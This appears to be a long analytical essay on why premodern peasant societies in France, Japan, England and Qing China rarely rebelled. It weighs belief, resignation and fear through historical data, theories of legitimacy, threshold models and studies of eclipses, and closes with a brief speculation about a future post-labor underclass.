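Nicolas's total works out at 66 rebellions a year, or more than one a week. Spread across France's roughly 40,000 parishes, that is one recorded rebellion per parish about every 600 years. If the true number was twice the recorded one, as in Ille-et-Vilaine, the interval is still 300 years. Rebellions were concentrated in certain places, and 45 percent of them happened in cities. Only 4,264 parishes, a little over a tenth, appear in the records, whereas about 19 percent would have appeared if the same number of rebellions had been distributed at random. The average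 rebellion had 164 participants, where the number is known, so roughly one French person in 2,000 took part in a given year.

Japan had roughly 63,000 villages. If the 3,212 protests against authorities cover the same years as Moore's total, there were 11 or 12 a year, or one per village every 5,500 years or so. White's wider definition gives one every 2,400 years or so. Both figures understate how often villages protested, because each protest counts once however many villages joined it. If the average protest involved twenty villages, which is only a guess for illustration, the first count would mean that a village took part about once in 280 years.

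Moore draws the same lesson from reading four books on Japanese protest in a row. He writes that most outbreaks stayed within one area and that the great majority of peasants were not rebelling at any given moment, although the books give the impression of widespread revolt. He adds that most people also stayed out of the major European revolutions. A theory of why agrarian orders lasted therefore has to explain why so many villages were quiet. Peasants may still have been discontented, since people can resent a lord all their lives without ever thinking it safe or useful to attack his steward.

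### What protesters asked for

In the French records, 37 percent of rebellions were mainly against state taxes. Another 18 percent were against courts, soldiers or police, often to stop an arrest, and 17 percent were about food, typically to keep grain from leaving the district or to force its price down. Many food rioters thought they had a right to affordable grain.

Japanese peasants mostly wanted a lower rice tribute, especially after a bad harvest. Lords commonly demanded 40 to 60 percent of the crop, as assessed in a land survey, and one lord got into trouble with the shogunate for trying to take 70 percent. Peasants also wanted corrupt officials removed, and they pressed village headmen to open their accounts. From the middle of the eighteenth century they increasingly demanded the freedom to trade, which the government restricted by selling monopolies.

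The people who made these demands accepted that there would be lords and peasants, and wanted the lords to behave better. Only 940 of the conflicts in HiSCoD, less than 5 percent, are in the category for attacks on castles and disputes over abolishing feudal rights. This figure is probably too low, because Chambru and Maneuvrier-Hervieu count protests against dues owed to a lord as tax riots. Gay also found a classification error in 15 percent of the HiSCoD entries that come from Nicolas's survey. But even if the category were several times as large, most protests would still be aimed at a particular burden or person.

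The wording of a petition is weak evidence of what the petitioners believed. In seventeenth-century Japan, peasants could lawfully petition only for relief from economic hardship, and presenting any other kind of petition could be punished by death, so even a village that hated its lord had reason to write humbly about the harvest. Moore suspects much of the deference was feigned. He finds better evidence in what peasants did during the many uprisings, when they had already broken the law. Members of an uprising (ikki) treated each other as equals while it lasted, but Moore found no sign that they developed a different idea of the state. He thinks most of them hoped for ordinary village life without the arbitrary treatment.

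### When rebels attacked rank itself

The English rising of 1381 is the best-known counterexample among the five societies. It began as resistance to a poll tax, but within weeks rebels from Essex and Kent had entered London, killed the chancellor and the treasurer, and obtained charters from the young Richard II that freed them from serfdom. In many villages people burned the manor court's rolls, the written proof of who was a villein and what he owed. According to the *Anonimalle Chronicle*, the rebel leader Wat Tyler then demanded at a meeting with Richard that no one but the king should have lordship and that the Church's land should be divided among the people. The chronicler had little sympathy for Tyler and may have exaggerated, but the charters and the burned rolls show that serfdom itself was a target. The king's men killed Tyler at that meeting, and Richard revoked the charters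 about two weeks later.

Rebels in southern Germany also called for an end to serfdom in 1525, as did Yemelyan Pugachev's followers in Russia in the 1770s. In these risings and in the English one, the rebels attacked a legal status that many of them or their neighbors held. They also appealed to an authority above their lords, whether God or a true king.

Japan came closest in 1868, after the lord of Aizu lost his castle to the new Meiji government's armies. The blogger ahorbinski's notes on a book by the historian Stephen Vlastos describe how peasants there sacked village officials' houses, held popular assemblies and fought over whether a headman's authority came from his family's history or from the villagers' consent. They challenged hierarchy in their own villages and looked to the new national government for support. Vlastos regards Aizu as an exception even among the 1860s uprisings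 that promised "world renewal", most of which targeted the property of moneylenders and rich neighbors.

### Why Japanese villages could organize

Vlastos (1990) found that peasants in Japan's scattered villages often acted together, although Gellner's model suggests they could hardly do so. He attributes this more to how the regime had organized them than to how badly it treated them. Each village owed the rice tax jointly, so when one household could not pay, the others had to make up the difference, and an excessive demand on some threatened all. Villagers already had a headman, meetings and a common interest, which gave them most of what they needed to protest. They could also hold lords to the lords' own claim to rule benevolently, and officials usually tolerated demonstrations more readily than rebellions.

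The same structure kept protests small, because a village that bargained with its own lord over its own tax had little reason to help villages under another lord. Vlastos concludes that peasants lacked both the ideas and the organization to play a leading part in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. Villages also became less united. Headmen and other prominent farmers led the appeals in the early Tokugawa period, but by the nineteenth century rich peasants had become moneylenders and landlords, and poorer ones increasingly protested against them.

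In *Ikki*, White covers the whole country and instead asks why protest increased while the economy grew. *Review of James W. White's Ikki* (2022) summarizes his answer as affluence and calculation, not misery. Farmers had more to defend, protested when they judged they were likely to succeed, and so kept the government from taking more of the gains. On this view, protest peaked in the 1860s because the regime was visibly weak, and later subsided because the Meiji state was strong enough to change farmers' calculations.

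Moore provides some independent support for this. He reports that tribute fell as a share of the harvest because yields rose while the land surveys went out of date, so many farmers had a growing surplus. But he thinks most of it went to peasants who were already well off, and that the number of very poor peasants increased. Protests also clustered around the famines of the 1780s and 1830s, which affluence does not explain. Both affluence and hardship could help explain the 1866 rising in Shindatsu, a silk district. Silk had let poor families stay on the land, but it also exposed them to the market. When the price of what they sold fell behind the price of rice, the poorest lost most, and tens of thousands of people rioted for six days. A growing economy can produce more protest because some people have more to protect or because others have become easier to ruin, and national totals do not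 show which group was protesting.

### Whether old states become fragile

If few villages rebelled and few rebels attacked rank, an order might still wear out as it gets older. The best-known test of this idea is Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, which applies survival analysis to premodern states. This is the method that doctors use to study deaths and engineers use to study machine failures. Its central quantity is the hazard h(t), the chance per year that a state of age t will end, given that it has lasted until then. The share of states that reach age t is

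S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

If states face a constant 0.5 percent risk of ending each year, 61 of every 100 survive to age 100, 37 to age 200 and 14 to age 400. If the yearly risk instead rises steadily from zero to 1 percent over the first 200 years and then stays there, 78 survive to age 100, 37 to age 200 and only 5 to age 400. Two patterns of risk can therefore produce the same share of survivors at one age and very different shares at earlier and later ages.

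Scheffer and colleagues found a curve like the second one, with a state's risk of ending rising steeply for about two centuries and then leveling off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) says that the analysis covered 324 states over five millennia and that the pattern appeared in Europe, the Americas and China, where dynasties seldom lasted more than about 300 years. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), a second database with 291 polities gave similar results. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires had found no effect of age.

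The result depends on what counts as the end of a state. Kemp and a colleague compiled the main database from historical surveys and encyclopedias (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). Its dates follow expert convention rather than a fixed threshold. An entry can end because a whole society collapsed, because a republic became an empire, as in Rome, or because one Chinese dynasty replaced another. CSER, the Cambridge research center where Kemp developed the data, describes a stricter version that counts a state as ended only if it lost independence for more than 25 years, and advises researchers to use both.

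Gaps in the record could also produce part of the curve. A kingdom that lasted twelve years is less likely to appear in an encyclopedia than one that lasted two hundred, and if many short-lived states are missing, young states will look safer than they were. The average risk may level off after two centuries because states that were weaker from the start have already fallen, even if each remaining state is still getting weaker. Scheffer and colleagues suggest growing inequality, extractive institutions, environmental damage and increasing complexity as causes of aging, but they measured only lifespans, so these remain hypotheses.

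The study is at best indirect evidence about the stability of the order of ranks. Kemp's data record the end of the Ming as a death, although landlords and tenants were still there the next year. Someone could run the same analysis on orders of rank, with the abolition of serfdom or noble privilege as the event, but they would need agreed dates for changes that often took generations, as the decline of villeinage in England did.

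### The orders that did not last

The five societies are natural cases for explaining stability because their orders of rank lasted a long time, but studying only orders that lasted can mislead. A feature helps to explain survival only if it was more common, or stronger, where ranks survived than where they did not. For example, even if all five societies had a religion that blessed the ranks, this would not explain why their orders lasted longer if those that broke down early had such a religion too.

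Some stable and unstable cases had similar institutions and can be compared. The Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BC and fell to revolts within fifteen years, while the Han, which kept much of the Qin administration, lasted about four centuries with an interruption. English villeinage held for generations and then faded in the century after the Black Death, though villagers had the same Church and mostly the same kinds of manor court as their grandparents.

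Research on protest has the opposite bias, because historians write about the villages that rebelled. Moore asked for detailed studies of peaceful villages, especially in the last decades of the shogunate, to find out whether their lords took less, their officials behaved better, or the villagers had some other reason not to rebel.

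## Belief, resignation and fear as explanations of obedience

People in a quiet village may have obeyed their lord out of belief, resignation or fear. They may have believed he had a right to rule them. They may have resented him but assumed that there would always be lords. Or they may have thought they could manage without him, but stayed silent because villagers who said so lost their land or their lives. One person can have all three motives, but different events would end each of them, so it matters which was the main reason people obeyed.

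### Weber and Beetham on legitimacy

Legitimacy usually means the belief among the ruled that those in power have a right to rule, a usage that goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he argued that habit, self-interest and affection, even together, are not a reliable enough basis for lasting rule, and that every system of authority therefore also tries to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy.

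He distinguished three grounds for that belief. Legal authority rests on the idea that properly made rules are binding and that officials may give orders under them. Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of old customs, and people owe loyalty to whoever holds a position created by custom. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an exceptional person, such as a prophet or a war hero. These are pure types, and real governments mix them. Lords in agrarian societies relied mostly on tradition, though English royal judges and Qing magistrates also applied written law.

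Weber knew that people often obey for reasons other than belief in a ruler's legitimacy. They may feign loyalty for advantage, or submit because they are weak and see no acceptable alternative. If a ruler's guards share his interests and his subjects are helpless, he can even drop the pretense of a right to rule those subjects, though he would still need some basis for the guards' obedience.

In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) called Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that if power is legitimate whenever people believe it is, legitimacy looks like the product of good public relations, and scholars cannot explain why people stop believing. Beetham proposed three tests instead. Power is legitimate to the extent that rulers gain and use it according to established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers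 and ruled can justify those rules, and that subordinates show their consent through actions such as swearing an oath or making a contract.

The two definitions give different answers when a system changes and beliefs do not. Suppose villagers think a lord deserves his dues because he protects them, and then he stops. By Beetham's tests his legitimacy has already weakened, even if the villagers still think he deserves his dues. This helps explain why a regime can be vulnerable before anyone protests.

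Beetham's tests are less helpful for finding out why a particular person obeyed. An oath counts as consent even if someone swore it purely out of self-interest, because it creates an obligation and lets the ruler show others that his subjects have accepted him. In most historical societies, only some subordinates could give consent, and a man could often give it for his wife, children or tenants. Historians can therefore learn little about what a serf thought from a ceremony of homage.

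Beetham also argued that rulers need legitimacy most when they depend on willing and skillful work, and least when the work is crude and the workers are easy to replace, as in many slave societies. In many premodern states, ordinary people owed their duties to local superiors, so the central government needed the loyalty of those superiors but had little reason to care what most people believed.

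### Gellner on fixed ranks

People can put up with a low rank without thinking that those above them deserve theirs. Gellner suggested that the ruling class of an agro-literate polity exaggerates its distance from the peasants, for instance by using a sacred language that they cannot understand. He thought this made inequality easier to bear, because visible and permanent differences seem natural and so are "not personally, individually offensive". One plausible reason is that a peasant's son who remains a peasant has not failed at anything, and his neighbors are in the same position.

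Conversely, Gellner wrote that barriers between unequal ranks are intolerably hard to maintain in a mobile society because people's movements keep undermining them.

He offered no testimony from peasants about how they felt, so this remains conjecture. The contrast in mobility makes more sense if it refers to how often people change occupations during their lives, and to whether law and custom openly assign them a rank. It cannot depend on how fast families rise and fall, because by Clark's estimates, family status in England persisted only somewhat more strongly before 1800 than it has since.

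Beetham reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Hereditary ranks produce some of the evidence that seems to justify them. Families raise children for the roles they expect them to fill, the children acquire different skills and manners, and the differences then look natural. The principle that positions should be open to anyone with the ability challenges this appearance, because it requires people to separate natural differences from those produced by upbringing. Beetham thought that ranks based on birth could not survive indefinitely alongside this principle, and that a society that had adopted it could not go back. The first claim fits the decline of hereditary privilege in the last two centuries. The second is a prediction from the logic of the ideas, and it would fail if people could lose their positions without first changing their minds.

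### Moore on suffering that seems inevitable

In *Injustice* (1978), Moore asked what has to happen before people who suffer decide that someone is wronging them. According to *The Dialectic of Decency*, a review by the political theorist George Kateb, Moore thought the key was overcoming the feeling that suffering is inevitable. People have to conclude that their conditions come from human decisions and not from nature, fate or God's will. They then stop seeing the authorities as parents. This attitude is hard to keep up, because people tend to relax once the authorities make some concessions.

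Moore thought that rulers and subjects have an implicit contract, and that people become angry when the stronger side breaks it. The breach can occur between rulers and subjects, between groups that do different work, or in the distribution of goods. Corruption, cruelty and incompetence can provoke this anger, but so can weakness. According to a 1978 review in The New York Review of Books, Moore found that revolts usually begin when a government can no longer protect people, and less often because a strong one oppresses them.

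Moore's main evidence comes from German workers between 1848 and 1920, especially the miners and steelworkers of the Ruhr. He found little envy or desire for revenge among them. Most wanted to be treated as people with feelings and to share more fully in the existing order. Industrial workers with unions and newspapers are an imperfect guide to peasants, but the Japanese rebels he describes had similarly limited aims.

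Moore also discussed people who seemed not to feel any injustice at all. He attributed this to beliefs that everyone shared in the case of India's Untouchables, and to the destruction of group life and self-respect in the case of concentration camp inmates. Both examples are open to doubt. The anthropologist Joan Mencher found some evidence that Untouchables rejected much of the stigma when they could do so safely. On the camps, the New York Review of Books objects that Moore relied too heavily on one writer, Bruno Bettelheim, and cites Józef Garliński's research on Polish prisoners in Auschwitz, who resisted more than anyone had thought possible.

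### The dominant ideology debate

Marxists faced the similar puzzle of why workers in rich countries had not overthrown capitalism, and many explained it by the power of ideas. *Ideology and Classes*, a summary of a 1978 article by the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie and Bryan Turner, sets out what they called the dominant ideology thesis. It holds that most societies have a dominant set of beliefs, and that the lower classes absorb these beliefs, which discourages radical dissent. Abercrombie and Turner rejected the thesis, and in 1980 they expanded their case into a book with the sociologist Stephen Hill.

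They argued that the dominant class, rather than the people it ruled, held the dominant beliefs. The medieval Church had only weak means of reaching peasants and never fully brought them into orthodox belief and practice. Its teaching did more for landowners, because Catholic rules on marriage and family helped regulate who inherited land and so helped keep estates together. In nineteenth-century Britain, likewise, the churches could hardly pacify workers who did not attend them. Modern societies have much better means of spreading ideas, but their dominant classes no longer agree on which ideas to spread.

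On this account, the lower classes obeyed mainly because of what Marx called the "dull compulsion" of economic relations. People have to make a living, and doing so keeps the system running whatever they think of it.

Peasants who skipped Mass or mixed Christian prayers with charms could still have believed that God wanted there to be lords. Their unorthodox practice is therefore weak evidence that the ideology of rank failed to reach them. Showing that it failed would require evidence of what they thought about rank.

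The Swedish sociologist Göran Therborn, who reviewed the book, agreed that belief in the rulers' right to rule does little to maintain most social orders, but he thought Abercrombie, Hill and Turner had not proved their case. They defined the thesis in three ways: by naming Marxist writers, by pointing to a growing emphasis on ideology among Marxists, and by drawing up their own list of claims. Their historical evidence bore on only one of these definitions, and they did not show that the writers they named held the views of feudalism they refuted. Therborn also objected to their closing remark that scholars had lately said too much about ideology.

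In his own 1980 book, Therborn argued that ideologies shape people's ideas of what exists, what is good and what is possible. Rulers who cannot persuade people that an order is good may still persuade them that no other is possible, so on his view resignation is partly a product of ideology. He also held that every ideology of rank creates some opposition, because it gives the people at the bottom an identity distinct from that of their rulers. Abercrombie, Hill and Turner replied in a review that he had not shown how this happens or when the opposition wins. This is a serious gap in explaining agrarian stability, because if ranks always generate opposition, the existence of ranks cannot explain why risings like the one in 1381 were so rare.

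### What people said when their masters were away

James Scott, a political scientist who lived in a Malaysian rice village that he called Sedaka, studied the problem by listening to private conversation. His later book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* distinguishes public from hidden transcripts. According to *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), a discussion of that book, the public transcript is how subordinates and the powerful behave toward each other openly, while the hidden transcript is what people say out of the other side's hearing. A tenant who praises the landlord to his face may mock him at home that evening. The powerful have hidden transcripts too, because they say things among themselves that they don't tell their subjects.

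Scott used this distinction to criticize the idea of false consciousness, the Marxist term for beliefs that mislead people about their own interests. In the thick version, people accept the values that justify their low position, while in the thin version they only think that their position is natural and unchangeable. Scott thought thick false consciousness could arise only in special conditions, such as when people expect to hold power one day, or when they live in isolation under constant observation.

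Scott argued against the thick version in *Weapons of the Weak*, pointing out that people do not call something just merely because they cannot avoid it. Peasants cannot avoid bad weather, but they curse it and hold rituals to change it. When poor villagers in Sedaka told him that protesting against combine harvesters was useless, they were speaking from experience, having tried and failed to stop the machines. Nobody there brought up land reform, since no party or official had ever proposed it. But when Scott raised the subject, almost all the smallholders were enthusiastic, and many said that about seven acres was enough for a rich family. They had been silent because they did not waste time discussing things they could not get, and that silence had looked like acceptance.

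He also cites studies of other poor groups. The sociologist John Gaventa found that coal miners in Appalachia had become resigned through repeated defeats. Farm workers in southern Spain told another researcher that dividing up the great estates was the only just solution, but they remembered with fear what had happened after the civil war began in 1936. A historian found that slaves in Virginia were invariably bold or impudent toward their masters when drunk.

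The thin version is harder to refute, because a serf who had never seen a society without lords might have been unable to imagine one. Scott replied that people can at least imagine the existing ranks reversed. They did so every year at Carnival in Catholic Europe and at Holi in India, when the usual rules of deference lapsed for a few days. Such festivals may have helped relieve tension, but Church authorities spent centuries trying to restrain Carnival, which suggests they did not consider it harmless.

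People who dared not rebel could still resist in small ways. Scott called acts such as foot-dragging, feigned ignorance and false compliance everyday forms of resistance, and considered them a kind of politics. According to a reader's comment on *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell thought Scott read too much resistance into such acts. Mitchell argued that if peasants confine themselves to petty theft and slow work because they think exploitation is inevitable, the powerful have already shaped their thinking. In *Weapons of the Weak*, the book Mitchell was criticizing, Scott had conceded only that power shapes what people consider practical. He denied that this makes them think the order is just, or that any social order seems inevitable to all its subjects.

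Scott's evidence is strongest for Sedaka, where he could ask people what they thought. Most medieval serfs left no record of their private talk, and he sometimes relied on novels to show how hidden transcripts work. His theory can also be untestable if both deference and grumbling count as signs of dissent. He acknowledged that villagers also face pressure in private, because the poor depend on each other and may say what their friends want to hear.

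### How fear can look like consent

People who hide what they think from their rulers also hide it from each other. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this. He called misrepresenting one's wants under social pressure "preference falsification", and argued that it can make a widely hated regime look secure until shortly before it falls.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that open defiance is worth v to a villager, because she can finally speak her mind. The lord can punish only one defier, whom he picks at random, and the punishment costs that person H. If n other villagers are already defying him, her expected loss is H/(n + 1). She will join them if v is at least that large, or

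n ≥ H/v − 1.

If H is 100 and v is 40, she needs at least 1.5 others, which means two. This number is her threshold.

In a village of ten people with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the person with a threshold of 0 defies the lord and nobody follows, because everyone else needs at least two others to rebel first. But if one of the villagers with a threshold of 2 gets a little angrier and her threshold falls to 1, she joins the first rebel. Two rebels are enough to bring in a third, three bring in a fourth, and so on, so a small change in one person leads all ten to revolt.

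In a second village, one person defies the lord and the other nine sincerely support the lord. Neither a traveler nor the lord could tell this village from the first one as it was before the change. But if one of the nine changes her mind, there are two rebels, not ten as in the first village.

Kuran applies the theory to the fall of communism in eastern Europe in 1989. He cites a survey from early 1990 in which 76 percent of East Germans said that their revolution had taken them completely by surprise. Beetham gives a compatible account, in which only force protects a regime that has lost its legitimacy, and the regime can collapse very quickly when people think its rulers are no longer willing to use force. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave people reason to think this when he made clear that his army would not intervene.

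The French countryside in 1789 looks like a similar agrarian case. In late July, within weeks of the fall of the Bastille, peasants in several provinces were attacking castles and burning the records of the dues they owed. This sequence does not prove that fear had been the main restraint, because rumors of brigands were frightening people into arming themselves, and the calling of the Estates General had encouraged villagers to list their grievances and hope for relief. Later testimony is not conclusive either, because after a revolution people have good reason to claim that they always hated the old regime.

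### What would tell the explanations apart

Private conversation can help distinguish belief from resignation and fear. People who think their lord has a right to rule should say so even among friends. But both resigned and frightened people may criticize him in private, so telling them apart requires seeing what happens when conditions change.

If the lord's soldiers leave and nothing else changes, frightened villagers should defy him fairly soon, while resigned ones should wait until someone convinces them that life could be different. If the soldiers stay but news arrives of a district that has managed without lords for years, resigned villagers, but not frightened ones, should begin to make demands. If the lord breaks a rule that everyone accepts, people who believe in the order should be the most indignant and should ask him to restore the rule.

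Real events rarely change only one condition. When the lord of Aizu lost his castle in 1868, his peasants had less to fear from him and also more reason to expect a new order, so either change could explain their revolt. White's finding that Japanese farmers protested when they thought they could succeed is ambiguous in the same way. Moore's finding that even peasants in open revolt had no alternative idea of the state is more informative, because fear alone does not explain it. Some of them probably accepted lordship, or could not picture a workable alternative.

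The historian Rosamond Faith has shown that in 1377 at least forty villages in southern England obtained extracts from Domesday Book, hoping to prove that they owed their lords no labor services. These villagers did not think their lords had a right to the services, and they were not resigned to performing them. They appealed to royal records either because they believed in the king's justice or because doing so was safer than relying on open refusal alone. The attempt failed, and the Peasants' Revolt began four years later.

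### Whether a future underclass would accept its position

L Rudolf L wrote that the feudal underclass mostly accepted its world because of its culture, and that a future underclass would do the same. If acceptance means compliance, the claim about the feudal underclass is right, since most villages were quiet in most years. It is much less certain that culture was the reason. Some peasants surely believed in the social hierarchy, but others burned manor rolls or sued their lords, and the rest may have kept quiet out of belief, resignation or fear.

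Belief would be harder to produce in a post-labor order, at least at first. Its poorer members would have grown up believing that people should earn their positions, and a fortune from holding the right shares at the right time is difficult to defend on those terms. By Gellner's reasoning, a loss of rank would also be more offensive to people who had expected to rise than to their grandchildren, who would never have known anything else. Owners might try to produce belief with AI persuasion, but control of the media does not guarantee it. Beetham noted that people who lived under the most tightly controlled media of the twentieth century often became skeptical of everything official.

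In a post-labor order, the dull compulsion of economic relations would mostly disappear, because people would no longer keep the economy running by going to work. Dependence on a basic income could replace it as a reason to obey, but someone would have to decide to keep paying that income, whereas employers paid wages because they needed workers.

Resignation could carry over to a post-labor order more easily than belief, because it requires only that people try to change things and keep failing. The miners Gaventa studied became resigned in this way. If AI systems did the work and guarded the property, people without capital would have little to withhold, so giving up might be realistic.

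Fear would depend on how much rulers could find out. Serfs had fields, kitchens and taverns where they could talk freely. Scott thought that spies damage such places more by making people afraid to talk than by what they report. AI that monitored conversations could have this effect everywhere. It could also identify people with low thresholds for revolt, so that rulers could buy off or isolate the villager whose anger would have set one off. But trustworthy anonymous polls would show discontented people how many others agreed with them, and could set off a revolt that secrecy would have prevented.

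Rulers might also depend less on anyone believing in their right to rule. Weber's ruler could ignore his subjects' opinions only if his guards stayed loyal, and the guards had families and neighbors among the subjects. Beetham gives the example of Iran in 1979, where mass protests wore down the army's loyalty to the Shah. If reliable machines replaced soldiers and officials, discontent could no longer spread from subjects to the people who enforce a ruler's orders. A future underclass could then obey for generations, as L Rudolf L expects, without ever accepting its position.

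## Religion as a support for rulers and a signal for revolt

Religion could give a peasant any of the three motives for obeying. He might believe that God had set the lord over him, accept his low rank as the result of an earlier life, or fear punishment after death. But religion also brought villagers together and taught them to interpret events in the same way. This made it easier for them to act together, so rulers' enemies could use the same beliefs that rulers relied on.

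### Doctrine, reward, ritual and clergy

A doctrine of rank explains why people hold different positions and what they owe each other. Around 1030 Adalbero, bishop of Laon in northern France, wrote a poem for King Robert II that divided Christians into those who pray, those who fight and those who work. He admitted that the serfs' toil had no end and that their lords lived on it. In his scheme, the other two orders gave the serfs prayer and protection in return. This exchange made rank look like a division of tasks, but it also gave people at the bottom a standard for judging those above them. In 1358, two years after the English captured the French king at Poitiers, peasants north of Paris rose against the nobles. The chronicler Froissart has them complain that the knights had betrayed the kingdom.

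Confucian teaching similarly held that a subject owed his ruler obedience, much as a son owed it to his father, and that the ruler owed his people good government. Miao, Ponticelli and Shao (2023), in *Eclipses and the Memory of Revolutions*, trace the political side of this teaching to the philosopher Mencius. He taught that Heaven gives an emperor the right to rule, known as the Mandate of Heaven, on condition that he cares for the people, who may overthrow him if he does not.

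The Hindu doctrine of karma adds a reward after death. It holds that a person's deeds in one life determine his birth in the next, so someone born into a low caste has earned his position and can hope for a higher one if he performs his caste duties. Weber thought no religion had produced a more consistent explanation of suffering, but low-caste groups often told stories that instead blamed their position on a trick or an accident that befell their ancestors. A lord does not have to provide the reward himself, and his subjects cannot check whether it arrives. Rebels can promise rewards after death just as easily. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping rebellion against the Qing from 1851 to 1864, promised heaven to followers who died fighting.

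Shared ritual shows people what their neighbors profess. When Qing astronomers predicted a solar eclipse, officials had to take part in a ceremony to "save the sun". Those in Beijing gathered in white clothes at the gate of the Ministry of Rites, where each could see that all the others had come, whatever they privately believed.

A ruler may not control the organized clergy that interprets the doctrine. In 1076 Pope Gregory VII excommunicated the German king Henry IV and released his subjects from their oaths to him. The German princes gave Henry a year to obtain absolution, so he crossed the Alps in winter and waited outside the castle of Canossa until Gregory absolved him. The princes had their own quarrels with Henry, but the pope's ruling let them oppose him without breaking their oaths.

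### Confucian norms and bad harvests

In *Can cultural norms reduce conflicts?*, Kung and Ma (2014) used Chinese local records to test whether a doctrine of obedience reduced revolt. They studied peasant rebellions in Qing counties between about 1651 and 1910, and measured the local strength of Confucian norms by the presence of Confucian temples and the number of "chaste women", typically widows honored for refusing to remarry. Crop failure set off rebellions, but its effect was significantly smaller where these norms were stronger.

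Temples could be a result of peace and not its cause, since counties that were already loyal may have been more willing to pay for temples to an official creed. Kung and Ma tried to rule this out by predicting each place's later norms from the Confucian sages it had produced between 500 BC and AD 550. This works only if the sages affected Qing rebellions solely through Confucian culture. But a district that produced scholars fifteen centuries earlier may also have had better land or older towns, and those advantages can last. Temples and honored widows may also indicate a strong local gentry, who could have kept the peace after a bad harvest by feeding the hungry or hiring guards.

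Confucian teaching did not make China peaceful. In *Violence in Ming-Qing China*, the historian William Rowe (2014) judges that late imperial China was probably as violent as any society in history. His judgment and Kung and Ma's finding can both be true, because Kung and Ma compared Chinese counties with each other, not China with other societies.

### Tremors and eclipses

The Mandate made natural events politically dangerous, since people took earthquakes and eclipses as signs that Heaven disapproved of the emperor. Most disasters also destroy crops or houses, so a revolt that follows one may have nothing to do with belief. Su, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Epidemics, Civil Societies, and Conflicts in Imperial China*, found that epidemics increased conflict under the Ming and Qing, and point to both scarcity and a weakened Mandate as reasons.

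The economist Ying Bai separated the two causes by studying tremors that people could feel but that were too weak to do damage. Bai (2023), in *Shaking Legitimacy*, reports that such tremors led to more conflicts. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2021) in *揺らぐ正当性*, one minor tremor increased the number of conflicts between subjects and government by 25.5 percent over the next 25 years. Disaster relief and Confucian academies reduced the effect, but military garrisons did not.

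The result for academies agrees with Kung and Ma's. The result for garrisons is harder to interpret because the government probably stationed troops where it expected trouble, which would hide any calming effect they had. A harmless tremor in one district also often came from an earthquake that was destructive in another. Refugees and higher grain prices could have spread from the damaged area, so the tremors may not completely isolate the effect of belief.

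Eclipses are a cleaner test because they damage nothing. Miao and colleagues used a chronology of Chinese warfare to identify 1,956 peasant uprisings between 1647 and 1911, and NASA's calculations to find which counties lay in the path of each total eclipse. Each path is thousands of kilometers long but usually less than a hundred wide, so it crosses some counties in a province and misses others. The researchers compared counties within the same province and year, and allowed for lasting differences between counties.

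In an ordinary year, a county had about a 0.45 percent chance of a recorded uprising. A total eclipse raised that chance by 15 to 18 percentage points in the year it occurred, with no clear change in the three years before or after. Eclipses did not coincide with more droughts, floods, earthquakes or famines, and leaving out the years of the Taiping rebellion did not change the result.

The effect is very large for a few minutes of darkness, but more than four in five eclipses still passed without a recorded uprising in a given county. Total eclipses were also rare. Any one spot sees one about every 375 years on average, so the roughly 1,900 counties in the data would have had about 1,300 between them over the period. If each raised the chance of an uprising by 17.5 percentage points, eclipses would account for some 230 uprisings, or about 12 percent of the total. Miao and colleagues name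 poverty and hunger as the main causes of peasant revolt, which is consistent with this rough estimate.

The records may exaggerate the link between eclipses and uprisings. Many uprisings come from local chronicles, whose writers knew the doctrine that an eclipse was a judgment against the emperor. They could have been more likely to note a disturbance, or to date it to that year, if an eclipse had just occurred. A single eclipse also crosses many counties on the same day, so there are far fewer independent events than the number of counties suggests. Miao and colleagues allowed for similarities among neighboring counties in the same prefecture, but one eclipse's path can cross dozens of prefectures.

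### How one belief could restrain revolt and release it

Two studies of the Qing period use temples as a sign of Confucian belief, and the belief seems to have had opposite effects in them. Kung and Ma found that crop failure led to less rebellion in counties with Confucian temples than in counties without them. Miao and colleagues found that the effect of an eclipse on rebellion was about 50 percent larger in counties with these temples.

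The threshold model of revolt, in which a villager weighs her gain v from defying her lord against the risk of a punishment H, can explain this. Suppose she also thinks defiance is wrong, which takes m away from what she gains. She will then join if the number of others already defying him is at least

n ≥ H/(v − m) − 1.

With H = 100 and v = 40, she needs two others if m is 0 but four if m is 20. If Heaven now condemns the emperor, defiance is no longer wrong, so m falls to 0 and she needs only two. The eclipse does not change the mind of a neighbor who never accepted the doctrine, because he needed only two from the start. When a doctrine stops applying, behavior therefore changes most among the people it had held back most.

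An eclipse can also start a revolt by leading people to expect that others will join. In a village of ten, even the woman who thinks defiance is wrong would join if she expected the other nine to, because her expected punishment would be only 10 and her gain 20. She stays home because she expects them to stay home. When the sun goes dark, everyone sees it at the same moment, knows what it is supposed to mean, and knows that the others know. People who privately think it means nothing may still join because they expect their neighbors to.

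Bai (2020), *Political legitimacy and stability*, offers some support for this second mechanism. According to its abstract, tremors had a much larger effect in regions divided by language and ethnicity, where people would otherwise have found it hardest to organize. But these were often frontier regions where Qing rule was newer, so weaker loyalty could produce the same pattern. The immediate effect of eclipses also suggests coordination, while an increase in conflict spread over 25 years would fit better with a lasting loss of respect for the dynasty.

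From the Han dynasty on, emperors tried to limit the political damage from eclipses by publicly confessing their faults, and they often cut taxes, pardoned minor offenders or let people bring petitions to the capital. The Qing court restricted astronomical books and instruments to a hereditary staff, who understood what causes an eclipse, but it did not try to correct the popular interpretation. An emperor who denied that eclipses showed Heaven's judgment of him would have given up his own claim that Heaven had chosen him.

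Encouraging loyalty could also backfire. In 1775 the Qing court honored loyalty to a ruler by publishing a list of 1,600 people who had died resisting its own conquest of China. This made it legal to build temples to them, and over time people used the temples to honor other rebels against the Qing. Miao and colleagues found that places with more past uprisings had more protests in the decade before the revolution of 1911, and that the link was stronger in places with these temples.

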